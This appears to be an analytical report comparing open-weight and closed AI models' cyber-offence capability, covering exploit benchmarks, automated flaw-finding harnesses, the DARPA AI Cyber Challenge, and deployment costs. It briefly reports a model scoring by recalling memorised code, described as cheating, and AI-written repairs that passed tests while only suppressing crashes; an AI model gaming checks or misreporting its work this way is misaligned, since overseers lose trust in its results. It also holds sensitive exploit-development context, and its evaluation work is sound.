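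Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and largely confirmed that it was a strong exploit developer. In 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference is well within chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none. GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

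This result matters more than most because exploit development was the reason for restricting Mythos. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in this skill and wrote that it was one of Anthropic's main motives for Project Glasswing. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it gains from presenting the model as dangerous. But it was also admitting that anyone could now download a model close to the one it had restricted in April.

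In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of tests. Kumari adds that Anthropic considered its own findings broadly consistent with this.

### Tests from October onwards

In October, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 harder scenarios. They draw on real incidents and require an attack in several dependent stages across a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. In similar but not identical tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed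 all twelve.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to complete a scenario, Kimi K3 followed about seven months later. That lag is similar to AISI's result for "The Last Ones" and suggests that open-weight models trail by longer on extended attacks than on short tasks.

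Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of flaw-finding. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Such memory won't help with code the model has never seen, such as a hospital's private booking system. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so both kinds of model may score too high. Nobody has shown whether memory helps open-weight models more.

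A smaller test reduces this problem by using flaws whose fixes appeared after the models' training ended. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini put eight models into the same harness and had each search Fider, an open-source web application for collecting user feedback, for 15 flaws that its maintainers had since fixed. They concluded that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but narrowly. All three work for Hacktron, which sells the harness and would like to depend less on closed models. One small web application is also a limited basis for generalising, though Fider is more like the software most security teams review than a browser engine is.

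In October, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a longer estimate than CAISI's four months for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined results in an index of cyber capability and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The two estimates may differ partly because they count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that the best open-weight model of the day matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Six and a half months before that newsletter is early April, which points to Mythos Preview. Four months before GLM-5.3's release in August is also April. On this reading, the estimates agree on which closed model was matched and differ only in the date they count from. If Epoch instead counted from GLM-5.3's release,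 the matching closed models date from January or February, and the two estimates disagree about the size of the gap.

The example also shows that the lag grows between open-weight releases. An institution that installed GLM-5.3 in late August had a model nearly level with a closed model released less than five months earlier. By 1 December, that closed model was almost eight months old, and the institution would have needed a newer open-weight release to reduce the lag again.

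### Level with April, behind September

If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released GLM-5.3's weights 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. That would be about three months before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast for rival models of this class. The forecast may still hold for Mythos Preview's other capabilities, since Anthropic's comparison mainly covered exploits.

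People who read that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos and people who read that Chinese models remain far behind can both be right, because the closed models did not stand still during those 143 days. ExploitBench scores make this visible:

| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected partners | 57.2% | CAISI |
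| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Leading US models | By July | 76.2% on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 54.4% | Z.ai |

The testers used different set-ups, but the gap is clear enough. GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and almost as high as Mythos Preview, but still 22 points below the closed models that the institutes tested in July. Mythos 5, probably the model that scored 78.0%, came out on 9 June, 80 days before GLM-5.3's weights. The gap is similar for complete exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12%, while the leading American models in July reached full code execution on about half of the 41 flaws.

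Closed models then improved again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the expected date for GLM-5.3's weights. On 1 December, AISI announced that this model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, a new range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no path deliberately left for the attacker, and its protection is much stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

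AISI did not report any result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy. GLM-5.3 probably could not solve the range without a much better harness, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve it despite scoring 22 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own comparison. AISI plans to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

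GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy do not prove that it could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reservations from AISI's technical report. The range had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. These reservations matter for judging how dangerous the Astra models are in practice. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI also tested without safeguards and which never succeeded.

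### The lag for those without access

All these estimates compare open-weight models with full-strength closed models, which most institutions cannot use. Kumari points out that CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included American models that only vetted users could reach. CAISI's four-month estimate therefore measures how far everyone else trails vetted users.

Two hypothetical national cyber agencies wanted to develop exploits in 2026 to prove that flaws in their own systems were real. The first belonged to Project Glasswing from the start and had Mythos Preview in April. The second was not invited, but 143 days after Mythos was announced it could download the weights of GLM-5.3, a model of similar skill. Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 39 days later, on 6 October. The second agency might have gained access to another strong model, for example through OpenAI's Trusted Access programme.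 If OpenAI had turned it down, GLM-5.3 would probably have been the strongest model it could get for developing exploits.

The public versions of the closed models would not have been much use for this purpose. Fable 5 passes blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it without its outside filters. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters on, completes almost none of the most sensitive requests. By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. An agency without special access to the closed models may therefore find that the open-weight model is ahead for exploit development.

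Such an agency can use the public closed models at close to full strength for work that the filters allow, so open-weight models have less to offer it. On some defensive tasks, though, open-weight models were already close to closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Those are the tasks a hospital's security team is most likely to need.

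## What published system designs add to a weaker model

An institution that downloads an open-weight model can also download a harness that others have built and tested. Ordinary software handles much of the work in a security tool, so a good harness may let a weaker model complete tasks it would fail on its own. The most complete harnesses are in cyber reasoning systems, which find software flaws, confirm them and often repair them without human help.

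### From source code to a tested repair

Most defensive cyber reasoning systems work through five stages.

| Stage | Work for the model | Work for ordinary software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose code to examine | Pick the riskiest parts | List recent changes and map which functions use which |
| Propose flaws | Read the code and suspect errors | Try huge numbers of inputs, flag known bad patterns |
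| Confirm them | Write an input that should trigger the flaw | Run the program on it and record what happens |
| Write a repair | Find the cause and draft a change | Supply the crash report and the relevant code |
| Test the repair | In some systems, judge whether the change removes the cause | Rebuild the program, repeat the trigger, run the project's tests |

If a programmer has just changed 200 lines of a program that opens image files, ordinary software can list those lines and every function that uses them, and the model picks which places to examine. The model might then flag a possible error in which an oversized image makes the program write beyond the memory it has reserved. A fuzzer, a conventional program that feeds its target huge numbers of altered inputs, looks for the same kind of error without understanding the code.

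To confirm the suspicion, the model writes a script that produces such an image, and the harness opens the image in a sealed copy of the program. That copy contains sanitizers, checks that halt the program as soon as it misuses memory. If the program halts, the flaw is real. The model then drafts a repair from the crash report. The harness rebuilds the program, opens the image again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, it sends the error back to the model for another try.

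A weak model gains most from the third stage, because the harness can discard its wrong guesses without taking up anyone's time. It also gains if it doesn't have to plan. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a harness that fixes the order of the steps in advance. Scripts compute every count, and an agent (a model working on one part of the job) never judges its own results. Two runs on the same code therefore differ only in the model's answers. This design prevents the model from pursuing a promising new direction, but also from losing track of a long task. Losing track is one possible reason GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's simulated company network.

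### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the largest competition for such systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AI Cyber Challenge began with 42 entrants, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the teams' code, the organisers' database and discussions with all the finalists. Many of the researchers belonged to the winning team, but they worked with the organisers and showed drafts to every finalist.

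The systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on challenges in the programming languages C and Java. The 48 challenges that counted came from 24 open-source projects, including Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic. A system had to search a whole project in 16 of the challenges and only a single code change in the other 32. The organisers had written most of the 63 flaws themselves, so the models could not simply recall those flaws from training. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

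Teams earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a correct repair. They could earn up to seven more by correctly linking the evidence about one flaw, and could lose as many for a wrong link. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and teams with many wrong submissions lost part of their total.

| Team | Final score | Total spending | Spending on models | Correct repairs | Total spending per correct repair |
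| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | $29,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | $21,100 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | $11,500 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | $12,200 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | $2,900 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | $1,100 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | $600 | 1 | $7,800 |

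The last column divides each team's total spending by its number of correct repairs. This overstates the cost of a repair, because the total also includes the cost of finding the flaws. Altogether the teams spent about $355,000, or roughly $960 per team for each of the 53 challenges they received (five did not count towards the score). Models accounted for only 22% of that. Most of the rest went on the machines that ran the fuzzers and rebuilt the programs, so a free model would have cut the total by less than a quarter.

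Reliability explains most of the difference between the scores. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up at first but then stopped scoring, probably because one Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a programming error in its submission step. Zhang and colleagues tested some basic techniques on the same flaws in the lab and concluded that a system that only applied those techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

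One of these techniques, fuzzing without a language model, found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists' systems together found another 22, mostly by using language models to read a code change, work out a complicated file format or satisfy a condition that random inputs almost never meet. An agency that protects software written in C could therefore benefit considerably from a cyber reasoning system, whichever model it chose.

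Trail of Bits came second after choosing to avoid the strongest reasoning models. It reasoned that a mid-tier model is enough if the harness divides the work well. Its models were closed, mostly from Anthropic, so the result supports using a weaker model but doesn't test an open-weight one.

### The code since the final

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its own system, says that DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems and helped them turn the systems into products. All seven are now open source. However, the teams designed them for large clusters of rented machines, which is an obstacle for an institution that wants to use one. Zhang and colleagues note that a small team of developers needs something that runs cheaply on one computer.

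Georgia Tech, home to much of the winning team, has since started a project called OSS-CRS to make the systems easier to run and combine. Fuzzing Brain has built a successor to its system. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, 2026) reports that the successor found 36 of the 40 C flaws from the final, along with 29 previously unknown flaws in 12 open-source projects, all of which the maintainers confirmed and fixed. The 29 are better evidence because the team had already seen the 40 in competition, and plain fuzzing finds 30 of those.

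Open-weight models played almost no part in the final. About 94% of the money spent on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. Two teams retrained open models, but only Team Atlanta deployed one, a version of Meta's Llama that selected relevant code for the repair stage. Zhang and colleagues explain that retraining was costly and uncertain, while prompting a commercial model was predictable. They suggest that a future competition include a separate track for open models.

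Five of the seven systems send their requests through LiteLLM, a library that gives many companies' models a common interface. Replacing Claude with a downloaded model in these systems should therefore take little new code. The results may not be the same, however, because the teams wrote their prompts and set their time limits for the models they had.

### Small models and the Mythos findings

Within two days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE had published an article claiming that cheap models could do much of the new model's work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take over a machine remotely. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million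 input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the full flaw and proposed essentially the right fix. Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, classified the code as robust, although it had done well on FreeBSD. Fort calls these results "jagged", meaning that no model is best at every security task, and concludes that a company's lasting advantage comes from its system.

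The main objection is that Fort's models had very little code to search. A reader in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real job is finding the needle in a haystack. The models received the faulty function, an explanation of what it did and sometimes a hint about the kind of error. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search, but replies that a good harness narrows the search in the same way before it calls the model.

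Fort's reply assumes that the harness picks the right function, which is often the hard part. *Ulysses* (2026) tested a system that builds exploits for web applications and accepts only those whose effects it can observe. It succeeded on 4 of 25 applications when it had to find the flaw itself, and on 10 when the researchers told it where to look. Fort's experiment also starts with the location given.

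He also did not let the models run any code, so the experiment does not show whether they could have built the exploits. When he asked how they would get around one practical limit in the FreeBSD case, none of them came up with Mythos's solution. Several proposed alternatives that he found plausible but did not test.

A second weakness emerged after publication, when a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. Fort takes this as further proof that the system matters, since something has to filter out the false alarms. The results are also a reason to doubt that the other five models understood the flaw.

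AISLE sells such a system, and its practical record is more persuasive than the experiment. Fort counts more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, and AISLE says a public scoreboard at UC Berkeley ranks it ahead of every frontier laboratory in three of eight categories. But AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record shows what a strong harness can do with whichever model suits the job. An institution restricted to open weights would have fewer models to choose from.

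SRLabs, a security consultancy, tested a setup closer to such an institution's situation. It ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a Mac laptop to review a financial app and a voting app, so that no source code left the machine. With the right harness, the model produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 and the much larger open-weight GLM-5, including some they had missed. The number of findings is a weak measure, however, because false findings also increase it. SRLabs judged the local model "almost" comparable and found that it worked best together with a cloud model that never received the code.

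### Chrome flaws and missing checks

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) built AgentFlow, a system that improves its own harness. It represents the harness as a graph of agents, with their prompts, tools and connections. An outer loop uses the target program's behaviour to identify which part of the harness caused a failure, then rewrites that part. Running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. Two were critical and could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

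This is the best evidence that a harness can help an open-weight model find flaws in a difficult target, since Chrome is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world and nobody had told the model where to look. It does not show how much of the gap between models the harness closed, because Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 only for their other test, a set of command-line tasks, and did not compare the two models on the same target. Finding a flaw in Chrome is also easier than fully exploiting one. Kimi K3, a later and stronger model, did not fully exploit any of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench.

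Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tests models on missing ownership checks like the one in the library example. Nothing crashes when such a check is missing, so fuzzers are little help. Semgrep scores each model with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall R (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model has to do well on both to score well. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 39% with only a prompt and a simple harness, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and newer Claude models scored 28%.

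The harness had a much larger effect than these differences. Opus 4.8 scored 53% inside Semgrep's own system, which first lists every point where outside requests enter the application and then directs the model to them. GPT-5.5 scored 61% in that system and 20% outside it, although Semgrep was not sure which harness had produced the lower figure. A good harness therefore greatly improves closed models, but Semgrep did not test the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its system, so how much that model would improve is unknown.

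Semgrep cautioned that this was one task, one dataset and one run, and its later results justified the caution. When it ran its benchmark again in August, GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% and the newer GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, according to Semgrep's report on GLM-5.3 (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6%. The benchmark ends when the model reports a flaw, so even a high score would not show that a model can write exploits.

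The August results also show that comparing tools by price per flaw can mislead, because the measure leaves out how many flaws each tool misses. GLM-5.2 cost $0.23 for each flaw it found and Opus 5 cost $0.44, but GLM-5.2 found 16% of the flaws and Opus 5 found 59%. A hospital that chose GLM-5.2 for its lower price per flaw would miss most of its flaws.

### Sakana's Fugu

The Japanese company Sakana AI sells Fugu, which it presents as a way to avoid depending on any single laboratory. The company's *Sakana Fugu* describes the system as a language model trained to call other models and combine their work, and promises frontier performance "without the risk of export controls". Sakana AI reports that a security version, Fugu-Cyber, scores 86.9% on CyberGym, comparable to GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview.

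Fugu almost certainly depends on closed models, because it coordinates "pools of frontier foundation models", as Sakana AI wrote in its first announcement of the product, and most frontier models are closed. Sakana says in its code repository that it updates the pool and retrains the coordinating model as new frontier models come out. The company has not disclosed which models Fugu-Cyber uses, according to AgentPedia, a website about AI agents.

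The arrangement spreads the risk, because Fugu could send work to other models if one laboratory withdrew its own. The Decoder reports that customers can also exclude particular models for privacy or legal reasons. But a government order covering several American laboratories at once could remove much of the pool, and a customer who excluded all closed models could not expect the advertised scores. Customers also need Sakana's permission, since they reach Fugu through its API.

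Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, a single downloadable model, scored only 2.4 points lower than Fugu-Cyber on CyberGym. CyberGym no longer separates strong models well, so the result is weak evidence about harder work, but it gives an institution that values independence no reason to prefer Fugu.

### Forty-four cheap attempts

A cheap model can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

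1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a closed model costs $12.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an open-weight model costs $0.28 and succeeds only 5% of the time. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, a user can make 44 with the open-weight model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^44, or about 90%. With 44 attempts, the open-weight model would match the closed model's 50% if it succeeded in 1.6% of them on average.

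This example uses real prices but invented success rates. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28, counting only tasks that both models always solved. The same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 gave $15.17 and $6.12, a much smaller price ratio. The price of one attempt with Opus 4.6 would cover two with GLM-5.2, and each of those would need a 29% chance of success for the two together to match a 50% chance with Opus 4.6.

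These are prices for easy tasks, since both models solved them every time. On the long simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ. An institution that runs a model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead.

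The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which can be badly wrong. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) scanned its most difficult repository, which contained 27 known flaws, five times with each of five models. GLM-5.2 found 14% of the flaws per scan on average. If every flaw had that same chance of discovery in each scan, five scans would have found 53% of them, but they found only 22%. Kimi K2.7 found 16% per scan on average and 26% across all five. Opus 4.8 gained almost nothing from repeated scans because it reported nearly the same flaws each time.

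Switching models hardly helped. Together, the five models found eight flaws, one more than the best model found alone, and they all missed the other 19. Many of the missed flaws had the same structure as ones the models caught but occurred in a less familiar place. For example, the models noticed that a check was missing when a user downloads a file, which is a textbook case, but not when a user lists documents. Semgrep's own system found two of the 19.

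Repeated attempts don't help when a model cannot do a task at all, and they help little when it rarely succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 44 attempts give only about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) asked models to produce working demonstrations of flaws in complex programs, including the engines that run code in Chrome and Firefox. It compared successful and failed attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but left out the open-weight models because they had succeeded too rarely.

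Finally, the system needs a way to recognise the one success among 44 attempts. If the flaw makes a program crash, the harness does this at almost no cost. If each attempt instead produces a plausible written report that takes a programmer half an hour to check at $60 an hour, checking all 44 costs $1,320, compared with $12.32 for the attempts themselves. False alarms also increase with the amount of code. A model that wrongly flags 5% of sound functions would raise 500 alarms in a program with 10,000 sound functions.

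Repairs are even harder to check automatically. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code repair flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, and 53 of its repairs passed every automatic test, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did in ways its tests did not cover. Claude Code's work cost $120, and checking it took one person-week. The most accurate of the leading finalists did better, but 16–21% of their submitted repairs were still wrong, so a maintainer could not safely accept them without reading them.

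### What a published design can replace

Much of the value of a published system is in mundane details. One flaw in the final appeared only when the program ran a second time, so systems that tried each input once discarded correct findings. Other systems treated five separate flaws as one because they were so close together in the code. An agency that starts from a finalist's code can avoid repeating these mistakes. It still needs programmers who understand the system well enough to fix it when a new project breaks it, as happened to experienced teams during the final.

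The code is also becoming easier to produce. Language models wrote more than 90% of Fuzzing Brain's system, and one of the smallest teams in the final took fourth place with it. Institutions with a few good engineers can probably build a serviceable harness even if nobody publishes one for their purpose, but so can a laboratory with a stronger model.

Published designs can narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models only so far, because anyone with access to a closed model can run it in the same harness. In the Fider test, the best closed models stayed slightly ahead for this reason. Better models can also make an elaborate harness less necessary. On Semgrep's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 with only a guided prompt scored higher in August than GPT-5.5 had in June with Semgrep's whole system. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler designs, but they think fuzzers and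 other conventional tools will remain useful as a check on models that make things up.

A published harness is therefore most useful to an institution that cannot get the strongest models and mainly wants to find flaws that a machine can confirm. It helps less with a hospital's booking system, where the worst flaw may be a page that shows one patient another's appointments. The program doesn't crash when this happens, so the harness can confirm the flaw only if someone at the hospital writes a rule stating who may see which record.

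## What it takes to run an independent tool

A national incident response team is the public body that helps organisations in its country deal with cyberattacks. Such a team can download GLM-5.3 and a published harness within a day at almost no cost. To run a tool built on them, it also needs machines with enough memory, somewhere to keep those machines, good reasons to trust the model with sensitive work, and people who can keep the system running.

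### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a server has to hold all of a model's weights in the memory of its AI chips. The total it needs is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A parameter is a single weight. Developers often publish weights at two bytes each. Engineers can round them to one byte or half a byte, which saves space but loses some precision. Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so it grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations running at once.

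The 744 billion parameters of GLM-5.2 take up 744 GB at one byte each. Large models usually run on servers with eight chips. Eight NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 GB each provide 640 GB, which is too little, while eight H200 chips with 141 GB each provide 1,128 GB. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide to running the model with the free program vLLM, lists a minimum of 893 GB, which is the size of the weights plus 20%. The table adds the same 20% for other models.

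| Model and bytes per parameter | Weights | With 20% added | Enough memory in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, two bytes | 1,488 GB | 1,786 GB | Two servers with eight H200s |
| GLM-5.2, one byte | 744 GB | 893 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| GLM-5.2, about half a byte | 410 GB | 492 GB | One server with eight H100s |
| Kimi K3, about half a byte | 1,561 GB | 1,873 GB | Two servers with eight H200s, or one with eight B300s |
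| GLM-5.3 Flash, one byte | 320 GB | 384 GB | One server with eight H100s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, half a byte | 17.5 GB | 21 GB | A well-equipped laptop |

GLM-5.3 needs the same machines as GLM-5.2 because it uses the same base model. Reports give its size as either 744 or 753 billion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, the smaller number is Z.ai's headline figure for this family of models, but the published GLM-5.2 files contain 753,329,940,480 parameters. The headline figure may leave out an extra layer that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, since the difference is about the size of one layer. That difference adds about nine gigabytes, which doesn't change which server a team needs.

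For Kimi K3, the rule gives 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes, or 1.4 TB. The actual files are about 160 GB larger because, as Runpod explains, Moonshot AI stored only part of the model at half a byte per parameter and kept the rest at two bytes. That difference can affect whether the model fits on a server. Spheron (2026), which rents out AI servers, calculates that a server with eight B200 chips falls about 25 GB short of holding Kimi K3.

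Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, about 40 billion in GLM-5.3 and 104 billion in Kimi K3. This makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need, since the next token may require a different part of the model.

### What the machines cost

On 12 November 2026, the rental company Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for a server with eight B300 chips, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3. Running it on 32 of the older H100 chips cost $70.40 an hour. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour. At Spheron's B300 price, a year of continuous use costs about $472,000. GLM-5.3 at one byte per parameter would fit on 16 H100s, which would cost $35.20 an hour at Spheron's H100 price, or about $308,000 a year.

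These are all spot prices, which are low because the rental company can take the machine back at short notice. A response team cannot risk that during an attack, so it would have to reserve capacity, normally at a higher price.

Whether a team should buy or rent a server depends on how much it would use it. Renting one continuously for three years at Spheron's price costs about $1.4 million, so buying saves money if the server, electricity, cooling and repairs cost less than that. If the team needs the server only 40 hours a week, renting for three years costs about $336,000, and buying is much harder to justify.

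Buyers also risk choosing hardware that is too small for later models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and a compressed version fits on one server with eight H200s. By the end of July, the company had published the weights of Kimi K3, which needs two such servers.

Paying for each token is cheaper still for a team that makes few requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Z.ai's own API price as $4.40 per million output tokens, so the hourly price of the B300 server would buy about 12 million. Z.ai's service produces 90 tokens per second, so a team would need about 38 conversations running at once, day and night, to use that many every hour. But a team using the API would be sending its incident data to a company in China.

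These figures cover one copy of a model, which is enough for a team of analysts but not for scanning a whole country's software. A set-up NVIDIA publishes for serving Kimi K3 to many users requires 32 H200s, twice as many as the model needs to load. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge spent about $960 per challenge. At that price, an agency would spend about $1.9 million to scan 2,000 programs once, mostly on computing other than running the model.

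### Own hardware, a domestic cloud or a foreign host

The response team can keep servers in its own building, rent them from a cloud company in its own country, or rent them abroad. The four tests of independence give different results for each.

| | Own hardware | Domestic cloud | Foreign host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the team run the tool without a supplier's permission? | Yes, once it is installed | No, but domestic law governs the host | No, and a foreign government can order the host to stop |
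| Can it inspect the tool? | Yes, including the machines | The model and harness, but not all of the host's systems | The model and harness, but not all of the host's systems |
| Can it adapt the tool? | Yes, if it has enough chips for training | Yes, and it can rent extra chips for a few days | Yes, but its training data leaves the country |
| Will the tool keep working if the supplier leaves? | Until the hardware fails | If another domestic host has suitable machines free | If the team can move to another host in time |

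A team that owns its hardware does best on these tests, but it still depends on whoever makes the chips. NVIDIA (2026) lists only its own Blackwell chips as supported hardware for Kimi K3. vLLM's developers have confirmed that GLM-5.2 runs on chips from AMD, another American company, and SemiAnalysis lists software for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips. A team that wants to avoid American suppliers may therefore end up with a Chinese one. The chips also need software from their makers. vLLM's current guide, *Kimi K3*, requires a recent NVIDIA driver, the program that lets a computer use the chips.

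Dependence on NVIDIA causes trouble more slowly than dependence on an API. If NVIDIA stops selling to a country, servers already installed there keep working, so the team has time to find a replacement before those servers break or become too small for its needs.

A domestic cloud company depends on the same chipmakers and may have few spare servers. The EU has 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has roughly 75%, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Brussels think tank CFG. During a large attack, many organisations could want the same few machines.

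A foreign host is the easiest option to start with and suits work that isn't secret, such as scanning public open-source code. For incident data, a team could combine rented capacity with a smaller model on its own server. GLM-5.3 Flash would fit on a server with eight H100s, but the team would need to test how much of the larger model's security skill the smaller one retains.

### From download to daily use

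Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a shared computing cluster in Bulgaria, illustrates the work involved. Users set aside 700 GB of storage and allow two to four hours for the download. They install specific versions of the supporting software, because others may not work with the model, and split the weights across eight chips. They can then spend 30 to 90 minutes tuning the program to the hardware. An experienced engineer could probably do all this in a few days.

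Keeping the tool available is harder. The jobs in Discoverer's guide end after 24 hours, which is fine for research but not for a response team that may need the model at any time. The harness also has to catch the model's mistakes. Kimi K3, for example, sometimes makes tool requests in a format that its own software isn't designed to handle. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) recommends checking each request and retrying if necessary.

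A team can begin adapting the tool by connecting the harness to its own logs, incident records and lists of installed software, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Retraining the whole model is far more demanding. The usual method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, so GLM-5.3 would need about 12 TB, the capacity of 11 servers with eight H200s each. Less demanding methods train only a small set of additional weights. Z.ai's code page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists two software packages for retraining these models. CFG warns that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it, and that standard tests can fail to detect the change.

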